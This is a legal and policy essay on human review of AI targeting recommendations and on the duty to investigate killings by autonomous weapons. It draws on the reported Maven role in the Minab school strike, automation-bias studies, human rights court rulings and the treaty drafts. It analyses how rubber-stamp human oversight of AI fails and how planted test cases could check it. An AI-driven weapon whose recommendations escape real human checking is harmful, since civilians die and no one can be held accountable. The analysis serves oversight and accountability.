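Suppose 90% of the targets a system recommends are right, roughly the accuracy the officers attributed to Lavender. A hurried reviewer approves 99% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones, while a careful reviewer approves 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Hurried reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right targets approved (of 900) | 891 | 855 |
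| Wrong targets approved (of 100) | 95 | 20 |
| Recommendations refused | 14 | 125 |
| Chance that an approved target is right | 90.4% | 97.7% |

The last row comes from dividing the right approvals by all approvals:

P(right | approved) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Here p is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the reviewer's approval rate for right targets and b is the approval rate for wrong ones. For the hurried reviewer, the chance that an approved target is right is 0.891 / 0.986, or about 90.4%. The chance was 90% before anyone looked at the target, so the approval raised it by only about 0.4 percentage points.

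An approval's value as evidence depends on the ratio of a to b. The ratio is about 1.04 for the hurried reviewer and 4.75 for the careful one. If a reviewer approves right and wrong targets equally often, the ratio is 1 and the approval is worthless as evidence, even if the reviewer refuses half of all recommendations.

Careful checking matters more when the machine is less accurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and identifying an object is not the same as recommending a target. But if 60% of the machine's recommendations were right, a target approved by the hurried reviewer would have a 61% chance of being right, and one approved by the careful reviewer would have a chance of about 88%.

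The careful reviewer also refuses 45 correct targets, compared with nine for the hurried one. An army may consider this a serious drawback. A police force has less reason to object, because it can often send officers or wait. Outside war, it would not be enough to justify a killing that 97.7% of approved targets are correct, since the state must show that force was necessary against the particular person who died.

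### Whether people defer to machines

Experiments suggest that people can defer heavily to a machine when they have little evidence of their own. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which a total of more than 500 participants played the operator of an armed drone. Participants briefly saw a series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian. They then classified one of the images without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion after their first answer, and they could change their minds.

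The robot's advice was random. When it contradicted participants, they reversed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance. The participants were not soldiers, no lives were at stake, and they had only a fading memory of the image to check the robot's advice against. The experiment is therefore a poor model of an analyst with a full intelligence file, but quite a good model of a reviewer who sees a summary for a few seconds.

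In an earlier study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could revise their answer. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, participants trusted highly trained humans more than highly trained AI, but less-trained AI more than less-trained humans. Familiarity with AI also made people more likely to rely on it, although Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance did not rise steadily with familiarity. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, and over-reliance was most common among people who knew a little about it.

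National security experts can be more cautious. In a study by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, they were less willing to start military action when AI, rather than humans, had analysed the intelligence. Christopher Whyte's study of decisions in cyber conflict found that people relied on AI more readily when it assisted human intelligence-gathering than when it was the only basis for an operation. But deciding whether to begin military action is very different from approving the 300th target on a list. These results support Shany and Shereshevsky's view that the extent of deference to military AI is an "open empirical question".

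A reviewer can also miss errors without trusting the machine too much, because errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search simulated luggage for a particular kind of object. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. A reviewer of machine recommendations likewise searches for something that is usually absent. If engineers improved a targeting system from 90% to 99% accuracy, its reviewers might become worse at catching the remaining mistakes.

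### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Machine recommendations reportedly played a part in the strike, which is the most thoroughly investigated of its kind. A UN fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

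In September the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, and had not strayed from the Revolutionary Guard compound next door (NPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026)). It also found that American forces had been reckless, not merely negligent, in failing to update their intelligence or confirm that the building was still a military target (Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026)). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

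The mission reached these conclusions without help from the people who had approved the strike, since the United States did not answer its requests for information and meetings. Outside evidence was enough because the building was plainly recognisable as a school. But that evidence could not show who had approved the target or what they had looked at.

The role of AI is much less certain. EconoTimes summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were involved in the Pentagon's unpublished internal review. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, had included it among its recommended targets. They also said that some staff at US Central Command had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and that the software had cut the work of preparing target lists from hours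 to minutes.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's retelling of the same investigation, adds that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. An analyst reportedly noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but logged this in a system not connected to the main database. If this is right, the reviewers relied on the software to check the data, even though its output depended on that data being correct. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

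Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports a contrary view from its own sources. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent images with older ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

The two accounts agree that people left an old record uncorrected and that other people approved a target based on it. Nobody has publicly established whether Maven's recommendation led anyone to skip a check they would otherwise have made. A longer review might not have helped if the reviewer had spent the time reading the same outdated record.

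The pace of the campaign left little time for checking targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds. This rate does not show how long each review took, because many people worked at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the strikes.

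Reports also differ on why the military considered the school a target. A Reuters story carried by Ynet says the UN mission found that the United States had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Bloomberg's sources pointed to the old database entry. Both may be true, but a reason written down at approval would have shown which one the reviewer relied on.

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that investigators had interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but the Pentagon did not release the results. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that leaders had for months put off ordering a standard intelligence review that could help explain what happened. On 23 October, nearly eight months after the strike, the retired general David Petraeus could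 say only that he believed a human had made the final decision.

Outsiders sometimes do not know to ask about software. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, an American helicopter attack killed two farm workers in a vehicle and maimed a third, known as Barakat. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that the Maven software had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. A commander clearly made the decision, but outsiders did not know to ask how far it depended on Maven until 2026, when a book by the journalist Katrina Manson made the software's part public. By then the military had already rejected Barakat's claim, and it never released the results of a second review.

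### How blame settles on the approver

A person who approves a target is easy to find and blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A human operator may absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The Uber crash in Arizona partly fits this description, since prosecutors charged the safety operator but not the company.

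The same could happen after an attack on a wrong target. The reviewer's name is on the approval, but other people chose how many targets to approve each day, what the screen showed and how old the data could be. Bloomberg's sources said that staff cuts also affected the civilian-harm specialists, who did not assess the school in Minab before the attack. A reviewer with two minutes and an outdated file could not have made up for all of this.

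Some approvers are at fault, such as a reviewer who ignored a clear warning, or who approved targets without opening the files despite having plenty of time. Human Rights Watch (2026) said that the findings on Minab "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military had to take all feasible precautions. Investigators should ask what a conscientious person could have discovered in the reviewer's position. If the answer is very little, they should focus on whoever designed the process.

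Officials can also blame the software. "The AI made a mistake" and "a human made the final call" may both be true of the same attack, and officials can use either to avoid explaining why they accepted such a weak check. Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them and that the policies let agencies and suppliers avoid accountability. Green proposed that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it.

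### Testing whether a review is real

Planting false targets among the real ones can show whether oversight works. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. Supervisors of a targeting system could occasionally add a file that describes a school as a barracks but includes a recent photograph of the playground, then check whether the reviewer opened the photograph and refused the target.

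Supervisors can use planted cases to measure b, the rate at which a reviewer approves wrong targets. Otherwise they learn it only after the wrong people have been killed. Ten planted cases would usually be enough to tell the hurried reviewer from the careful one, since the first would approve nine or ten and the second about two. Estimating b precisely takes more cases. Even if a reviewer approved ten false targets out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

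The false targets must resemble the machine's real mistakes, which supervisors may not know about. If everyone believed the database entry for Minab, nobody would have thought to plant a similar error. The system must also make it physically impossible for a false target to be sent to a weapon. Police face a further danger, because a border operator who sees 50 drills for every real alert might start to assume that every alert is a drill and approve a shot at a real person. Police should therefore run most tests in separate training sessions, even though operators will probably be more careful when they know they are being tested.

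Refusal rates are easier to collect. In the example above, the hurried reviewer refuses 1.4% of recommendations and the careful one 12.5%, so supervisors should look more closely at a unit that almost never refuses. But the rate alone proves little. A reviewer who refused 12.5% of targets at random would match the careful one's rate, yet each approved target would still have only a 90% chance of being right. A low rate can also mean that the machine has improved. If 99% of its recommendations were right, the careful reviewer would refuse about 6%. Supervisors should not set a quota for refusals, because reviewers could meet it without checking anything.

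A minimum review time would rule out 20-second approvals of planned attacks, and it would take less time than commanders might fear. Reviewing 1,000 targets for five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or a little over eight hours for ten reviewers working at once. But a reviewer can let the five minutes pass without examining the target. Police also can't wait out a fixed delay when a gunman is about to fire, so in policing the minimum could apply only to earlier decisions, such as whether to deploy the weapon.

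Written reasons are most useful when the reviewer must include a fact that is not in the machine's summary. A form could require the date of the most recent image the reviewer examined and the strongest evidence that the target was civilian. For the Minab school, a reviewer filling in such a form would have had to look for a recent image or admit to not having one. Reviewers may eventually copy old answers or have software draft them, so someone needs to compare a sample of the answers with the log of files the reviewers opened.

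After Minab, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a human. Such a check might well have flagged the school, because it uses a different source, which a hurried human reviewer does not. But reviewers may start to assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike, much as some of Central Command's staff reportedly assumed that Maven would flag old data.

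### The case for keeping even a weak check

Shany and Shereshevsky defend human approval even when people defer to the machine, because they think it matters that a person can still refuse. Soldiers often act under fear, orders and pressure from their comrades, yet courts hold them criminally responsible because they still have a choice. A soldier who usually accepts the software's advice also has a choice, so the target can still have some hope that the soldier will hold back, which is not possible with an autonomous weapon.

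This is a reasonable argument about human agency and dignity, but Shany and Shereshevsky expressly leave aside whether people can adequately verify the software's output, a question an investigator has to address. The reviewer's power to refuse shows that they could have prevented a death, but not why the target seemed lawful.

A named reviewer can still be a valuable witness to how the system worked in practice. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from officers who said they had approved its targets with hardly any checking. A log might have recorded 20-second approvals, but probably not that officers used the time only to confirm that the target was a man. Bloomberg's account of Minab also depended on people who were willing to talk. An autonomous weapon would leave fewer such witnesses, although its commanders and engineers could still speak.

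This kind of evidence helps investigators judge the procedure more than the individual death. If the sentry gun's operator admitted that nobody on the night shift ever opened the video, investigators would have good reason to blame the police force for how it ran the post.

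## Whether a duty to investigate can support a ban

Even with good records and a human approver, investigators may never learn why someone died. But a state can fail to explain a killing without breaching its duty to investigate, and even a breach does not necessarily make the weapon unlawful. An opponent of autonomous weapons therefore cannot conclude from unexplained killings alone that states should not use such weapons at all.

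### Means and results

Lawyers distinguish obligations of means from obligations of result. A surgeon has an obligation of means, because she must operate with proper care but need not cure every patient. A shop that has sold a table has an obligation of result, because the customer can demand the table however hard the shop tried to deliver it. The duty to investigate is an obligation of means.

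The European Court of Human Rights explained this in *Hugh Jordan v. the United Kingdom* (2001). In November 1992 a police officer known as Sergeant A shot dead an unarmed man, Pearse Jordan, in Belfast. According to the judgment, it was unclear whether Sergeant A had shouted a warning and whether Jordan already had his back turned. Police officers and civilian witnesses contradicted each other on several such points. The Court ruled on the investigation but declined to decide whether the killing was lawful, because an inquest and a civil case were still pending.

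An investigation must be capable of leading to the identification and punishment of those responsible. But the Court called this "not an obligation of result, but of means", and accepted that obstacles may prevent progress in a particular case. It also tolerated some flaws: the police had moved cars away from the scene and had not taken Sergeant A's gun immediately, but he handed it in later and there was satisfactory evidence of how many bullets he had fired.

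The Court still found the United Kingdom in breach, mostly because of how the system worked. Officers from Sergeant A's own force had investigated him, and the prosecutor had given no reasons for not charging anyone. More than eight years after the death, the inquest had not finished. Under rules from 1963, nobody could make Sergeant A give evidence at the inquest, so the coroner had only the records of his police interviews, which were not enough to judge whether he was reliable or credible.

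The rule about witnesses is the most relevant to autonomous weapons. It was almost thirty years old when Jordan died, and it prevented the coroner from questioning Sergeant A, whatever effort the coroner made. An obligation of means can therefore cover the arrangements a state makes before a death as well as its efforts afterwards. A gun whose shots cannot be explained would put a coroner in a similar position. But the United Kingdom could solve its problem by changing the rule, and the Court declined to specify in detail which procedures a state must adopt.

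### What courts excuse in war

The Court makes allowances for danger and disorder. Khairullin, in *ECHR, Jaloud v. The Netherlands*, reproduces the Court's account of a shooting in south-eastern Iraq on 21 April 2004. At about 2 a.m., people in a car fired at a checkpoint and drove off, and a Dutch patrol came to help. Soon afterwards a Mercedes approached at speed and hit a barrel in the road. A Dutch lieutenant fired 28 rounds at it, and Iraqi guards may have fired too. Azhar Sabah Jaloud, a 29-year-old passenger, died.

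In *Case of Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the duty to investigate. The legal blog post *This week in Strasbourg* (2014) quotes the Court as willing to make "reasonable allowances" for investigators in a foreign country that was still recovering from war and where some people were armed and hostile. But key witness statements had not reached the judicial authorities, nobody had taken precautions against collusion before investigators questioned the lieutenant, and the autopsy was inadequate. Dutch officials could have passed on the statements and kept the witnesses apart even in a dangerous country.

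The ruling gives governments little detailed guidance. *Reflections on Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014) criticises the Court for not setting out unambiguous obligations and predicts that the Dutch authorities will probably not change their policy on investigations. The ruling gives armies even less guidance on what their weapons should record.

The Court excused much more in *Hanan v. Germany*. Rešlová reproduces the facts in *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*. In September 2009, insurgents near Kunduz, Afghanistan, hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank. A German officer, Colonel K., had someone repeatedly ask an informant whether civilians were present, and the informant said no. The American pilots suggested flying low to scatter the crowd, but the colonel refused and ordered them to bomb the tankers. The two bombs killed Abdul Hanan's sons, aged 12 and 8, and many other people.

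German investigators reached the sandbank almost eleven hours later. The bodies were gone by then, and the team was attacked while it worked. Nobody ever established how many people had died. A German prosecutor thought about fifty had been killed or injured, an Afghan commission counted 99 dead, and a UN list gave details of 109. The prosecutor said local social and religious customs ruled out exhuming bodies or testing DNA.

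The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation, according to its press release, which appears in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). The official summary of *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) says the authorities had established the facts thoroughly and reliably enough to determine whether the force was legal. Mehta's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) calls this finding unconvincing. ECCHR, the legal organisation behind the case, was also disappointed, but its *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021) stresses that Germany had to investigate to the Convention's standards.

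The German prosecutor wanted to clarify two main points, the exact number of victims and what the colonel had believed. The colonel's criminal liability depended on his beliefs, so the prosecutor could decide it without the exact number. He could test those beliefs against statements from the colonel's colleagues, the radio traffic and the aircraft's video. After an attack by an opaque weapon, investigators might know exactly who had died but not why the weapon had attacked them. The obstacles to the investigation at Kunduz also came mostly from the fighting and local customs, whereas a state chooses its own weapons. In war, investigators could still ask commanders what they had expected an autonomous weapon to do, so *Hanan* would give an army some protection, but a police force in a peaceful city could rely on it much less.

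### When a failed inquiry breaches nothing

A critic could draw several objections to a ban from these cases. The first four are reconstructions, not the published views of a particular lawyer. The first is that the duty requires only reasonable effort. If the police question everyone involved, test the gun and hire good experts, but still cannot explain the death, they have done what the law requires, and there is no breach for a ban to prevent.

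The best reply is that efforts made before the death may also count. Suppose the sentry gun's log is missing after the gun kills the farmer. The state has probably done enough if lightning destroyed a well-protected recorder, but probably not if the recorder broke a month earlier and nobody repaired it. It would be odd to treat a police force more leniently because it had saved money by buying a gun with no recorder. The rulings on masked officers and unavailable witnesses support this reply, although they are not about buying weapons.

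If this reply succeeds, a state can be at fault for choosing an opaque weapon. But the state could have avoided that fault by buying a recorder, so the reply does not support a ban on autonomous weapons.

### A duty that begins with a death

Another objection is that the duty to investigate arises only once there may have been a killing, and by then the state already has the weapon. If the inquiry is poor, the state should carry out a better one rather than give up the weapon. In *Jordan*, the Court objected to how the authorities had investigated Sergeant A but did not object to his having a gun.

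The law on torture provides a good reply. The UN Convention against Torture expressly requires states to investigate when there are reasonable grounds to believe that torture has occurred. Tan explains that this duty is in principle preventive, since states must set up monitoring that can detect torture, particularly in places of detention. Similarly, the International Court of Justice said in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012) that states must make torture a crime as soon as the treaty binds them, "equipping themselves with the necessary legal tools" for prosecution. International law therefore already requires states to prepare for some investigations before there is anything to investigate.

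The comparison has limits. The torture treaty expressly mentions investigation, while the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not. According to Tan, two states argued during the drafting of General Comment 36 that the Covenant creates no duty to investigate in armed conflict. Preparing for an investigation is also different from giving up whatever might need investigating. For example, states' duty to monitor their prisons for torture is not understood to require closing them.

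Torture law also supports the critic on one point. The UN committee that monitors the treaty treats the duty to investigate torture as completely independent of the ban on it, so a state can breach the duty even if nobody proves that torture took place. The duty to investigate killings is independent in the same way. A bad investigation therefore does not make the killing unlawful, and it cannot by itself make the weapon unlawful either.

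The objection fails if no better inquiry is possible. Suppose that a model of gun has killed three people and investigators could not explain any of the deaths because the gun never records what it detects. Telling the police to investigate a fourth death more carefully would achieve little, so they would have to modify the gun or stop using it. This is a good reason to suspend that model, but not to ban one that keeps proper records.

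### Artillery and the lone police officer

An argument for banning any weapon whose killings are hard to investigate may prove too much, because it could also forbid artillery and solo patrols by armed police, which almost everyone accepts. Artillery crews often fire at people they cannot see, many kilometres away, and the shell destroys itself. A police officer who shoots someone in an empty alley may be the only living witness. Killings can be hard to investigate even when humans control the weapon. At Kunduz, people chose the target and flew the aircraft, and the death toll is still unknown.

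Artillery is the easier case to answer, because somebody chose the coordinates and can explain why. The law of war judges the attack largely by what the commander expected it to do, so investigators do not need to know why the shell killed one soldier and not another. Police could not use artillery this way, because they must justify each death individually.

The officer in the alley is a better comparison. The officer knows why they fired, but may lie or, like Sergeant A, decline to testify. States respond by requiring reports, collecting forensic evidence and issuing cameras. They could respond to autonomous guns in much the same way.

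The cases still differ, because an officer is only sometimes the sole witness, whereas with an opaque gun the same evidence is missing after every shooting. Using such a gun is more like ordering police officers never to explain why they fired. Few people would defend that order, but the obvious remedy would be to withdraw it rather than disarm the police.

### A gun with perfect records

The duty to investigate may also give little support to people who think that a machine should never decide to kill. Suppose a gun keeps such good records that independent investigators can reconstruct every shot within an hour. The duty then provides no objection to the gun, even if the gun regularly kills people whom officers could have arrested. Those killings would be unlawful for other reasons, and the records would help to prove it.

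*Jordan* requires an investigation to be capable of leading to the punishment of those responsible. This is better understood to mean that investigators must be able to identify a guilty person if there is one. The inquiry into the death of Jean Charles de Menezes was adequate even though no individual officer faced trial. On this reading, and contrary to one possible reply, an investigation could meet the requirement even if an autonomous gun killed someone and nobody was criminally guilty.

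Spagnolo suggests another reply by citing an expert who warned the British parliamentary inquiry that transparency measures can divert scrutiny from important but less visible systems. For example, a police force might keep excellent records of its gun's targeting software but none of a separate program that decided which neighbourhoods should have guns. Investigators would need records of both. The warning is therefore a reason to audit more of the process, but it does not show that auditing can never be enough.

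Supporters of the argument could also admit that it covers only part of the problem. A rule that makes killings easier to investigate is useful even if it doesn't settle whether machines should kill.

### State responsibility without an individual culprit

Some opponents of autonomous weapons fear that nobody would be responsible for the deaths these weapons cause. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the state would be. Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for the wrongful acts of its officials, in principle whether or not any of them had a guilty mind.

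Pacholska imagines a military base with an automated defence system. One evening, villagers fleeing an attack approach the base, carrying machetes for protection. They ignore warnings, and the system identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they say the group is hostile, and the commander authorises the attack. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without asking anyone. Pacholska uses "fully autonomous" more narrowly than usual, for future weapons that can change their own rules beyond a preset framework.

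Pacholska argues that if the fully autonomous system fires, the commander broke the law by using it. The commander is a state official, so the state is responsible. But if a commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake, there may be no violation for the state to answer for. That gap comes from the law of war, and it would be the same if only human sentries had made the mistake.

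Pacholska also sees that blaming the commander could be unfair if the weapon had passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in conditions like those of its tests. Pacholska proposes changing the law to treat fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state, so that the state answers for them directly.

The argument weakens the claim that nobody would answer for a death, but it does not remove the need to investigate. The Court said in *Jordan* that a state cannot meet its obligations merely by paying damages. After the Kunduz airstrike, Germany paid $5,000 for each of 91 people killed, although nobody had established how many people had actually died.

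State responsibility may depend on what investigators find. Pacholska notes that international law usually excuses a simple mechanical malfunction as an event beyond the state's control, whereas a state may be responsible for a design fault it overlooked. If the weapon's records are missing, investigators may be unable to tell a malfunction from a design fault. Pacholska deliberately does not address what a state must do before it deploys a weapon, so the analysis does not rule out a duty to make killings investigable.

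### Other grounds for a ban

Opponents need an objection that better records would not answer to support a complete ban. One such objection is that a machine cannot judge whether lethal force is necessary and proportionate. In 2017 Spagnolo thought it reasonable to doubt that robots could do this outside war, and extended the concern to weapons that a human supervises. If the doubt is justified, the weapon would kill unlawfully, which is a more direct objection than the difficulty of investigating the killings. But machines have improved greatly since 2017, and an objection based on their abilities supports a ban only until someone shows that a particular weapon can meet the standard.

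The law of war requires attackers to take precautions, such as checking that a target is military. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, reads these rules as requiring a certain analysis, which future weapons may carry out as well as people or better, and argues that nothing in the law of war requires human judgement. But the International Committee of the Red Cross says that the people who plan and carry out attacks must make these judgements. Jensen replies that states' views vary too widely for anyone to claim that a prohibition already exists.

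Jensen's argument does not apply to policing, which follows stricter rules. The argument also gives states a reason to keep good records, because if a machine performs an analysis that the law requires, investigators need to be able to check that the machine did it properly.

Objections based on human dignity apply however well the weapon performs. Some writers hold that a machine degrades its victims because it cannot understand the value of a life. Others hold that only human reflection can justify killing. Shany and Shereshevsky question both views because people program and deploy the weapon, and it is unclear how their decision differs morally from that of a soldier who fires at coordinates supplied by a distant headquarters.

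Shany and Shereshevsky base their own case on the freedom to refrain from lawful force. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never obliges them to. They cite George Orwell's experience in the Spanish Civil War. He could lawfully have shot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, but he decided not to. An autonomous weapon would attack whenever its programming allowed, so armies might end up always using all the force the law permits. The people it targeted would also lose any hope that someone might spare them.

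They concede that a weapon that greatly reduced suffering might be justified despite the loss of choice, and that engineers might one day build weapons that sometimes hold back as humans do. They also note that the right to life is not absolute in most respects, which complicates the case for a sweeping ban.

The argument from restraint is harder to apply to the police. Police may kill only as a last resort, so there are fewer lawful killings they could refrain from. They also have a duty to protect others. If an officer spares a gunman out of pity, a hostage may die. Even so, the farmer at the fence might reasonably prefer to face a guard who could have second thoughts.

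The table compares these objections with the one based on investigation.

| Objection | Would complete records answer it? | Would a more accurate weapon answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators cannot explain a death | Largely | No, though there might be fewer deaths to explain |
| The weapon cannot judge necessity and proportionality | No | Possibly |
| Only a person may decide to kill | No | No |
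| Nobody can choose to spare a lawful target | No | No, but saving many lives might outweigh it |

Dignity and the freedom to refrain are therefore the best grounds for a lasting ban, but their legal basis is less certain. Shany and Shereshevsky find some support for them in the law of war's general principle of humanity and more in human rights law. However, they doubt that states will accept either as a source of binding rules on human control.

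In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross tried to derive a specific rule from general principles. It published guidance that soldiers should use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, but important states and commentators largely rejected it. A ban derived from the duty to investigate could meet the same resistance.

### Four possible conclusions

The premises easily support the most modest conclusion, that officials who review a new weapon should consider whether anyone could investigate the deaths it might cause. General Comment 36 already says states should consider how a weapon affects the right to life, and investigation is part of that right. But officials could still approve a gun after noting that it keeps no useful records.

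A duty to record would be stricter. The premises support it most clearly for police weapons that use software to distinguish between people, because the software may hold the only evidence of why the weapon fired, and recording is a small burden. But the state only has to make reasonable arrangements for obtaining the evidence, so it could do without an internal log if another source were just as good. A log of decisions would also be no use for a mine that explodes whenever someone steps on it.

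A conditional ban would forbid a state to deploy a weapon until it had shown that investigators could do their work. This depends on the disputed premise that a state may not choose equipment that prevents it from meeting its own duty to investigate. If that premise is accepted, the ban would apply when the missing evidence was needed to decide whether a killing was lawful, the state could foresee its loss, and nothing else could replace it. A police drone that explodes on its target without first transmitting any data would probably fail this test. In war, *Jaloud* and *Hanan* suggest that judges would excuse the loss of evidence to jamming or enemy fire, but they might not excuse an army that had left out a recorder to save money.

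The duty to investigate killings does not support a ban on all autonomous weapons. It would do so only if nobody could ever properly investigate a killing by such a weapon, and independent investigators could plausibly do that for a sentry gun that keeps a good log. A legislature might still reasonably prefer a ban because it does not trust the police to keep honest logs, or because a ban is easier to enforce than a technical standard.

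## Auditability and human control in military policy and treaty drafts

States have been more willing to put in writing that people must control autonomous weapons than that the weapons must keep records. But the main texts do not require a person to make each decision to attack, and they do not base the requirements for human control or records on the duty to investigate killings. The most detailed record-keeping rules are in civilian AI laws, which exclude military use.

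### The expert group's text on human control

The most widely negotiated text comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons. A CCW expert group met formally for 30 days over three years to draft elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The group adopted these non-binding elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week.

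The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should keep each weapon under a responsible chain of command, be able to deactivate it in time, and limit its targets, its area, how long it operates and how many attacks it can carry out autonomously. A limit on the number of autonomous attacks makes sense only if the weapon may carry out some of them without a fresh human decision, so the draft required something closer to control over a mission than over each shot.

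These measures became paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft, and delegates argued over it until the last week. The chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns, according to its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

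Ireland suggested that people should remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this would contradict the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could intervene meaningfully when an air-defence system has only seconds to stop a missile. The chair's wording let people exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh warned that this must not make human involvement "merely remote or procedural".

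The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which strongly supports a treaty, did not ask for a human decision on each shot either. It told the group that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Before the text was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the references to control as requiring constant direct human control, according to a transcript published by the United Nations.

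The July 2024 draft included weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", which a British campaign group supported as a way to close loopholes (Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024)). The December 2025 draft omitted this wording and covered weapons that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A state could therefore argue that the text does not cover its weapon if an operator approves every alert, even without looking.

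### Traceable to whom

The expert group included traceability in its text, removed it and later restored it. In an early draft, the group asked states to make the weapons' effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". It dropped this wording from the December 2025 version. Human Rights Watch asked for the wording's return in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), arguing that these qualities make human control meaningful.

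The requirement was back by July 2026, in paragraph 39(c). The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the new version as covering the weapons' operation and functioning. That would be more useful to an investigator than the traceability of effects, because the effect of a shot is usually obvious but the reason for it is not. However, the ICRC valued the paragraph for helping to prevent indiscriminate attacks, and neither organisation argued that investigators would need the records.

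The early wording also had the wrong audience for an investigation, since it covered only the people responsible for using the weapon.

Traceability may have been dropped from the text in the final week. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, did not mention traceability or explainability when he summarised the agreed elements. His summary included a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and expected effects in different circumstances, but a commander can understand a weapon's expected effects from test results, without any record of a particular attack. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the text had lost important paragraphs.

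Turkey also said that, in its understanding, nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. Turkey was probably thinking of its arms industry, but investigators would need the software to replay a weapon's decision.

### The clause on investigations

Under the December 2025 draft, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. The drafters used only "should" for most of the measures on human control.

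This clause is still much weaker than the duty in human rights law. Its mechanisms are internal, so an army could meet it by investigating itself, and the draft gave no role to the victim's family or the public. It did not require the weapon to keep evidence for investigators, and it did not present human control as a way to make investigations possible. After the text was agreed, France listed the practical implementation of accountability among the subjects that still needed work.

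Some participants connected control with accountability. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Panama told the group in September that states must keep the concept of human control so that they can determine who is legally responsible for a violation or war crime. That is the closest any state came in these debates to the argument from investigation, but Panama was concerned with who was responsible, not with why a weapon fired.

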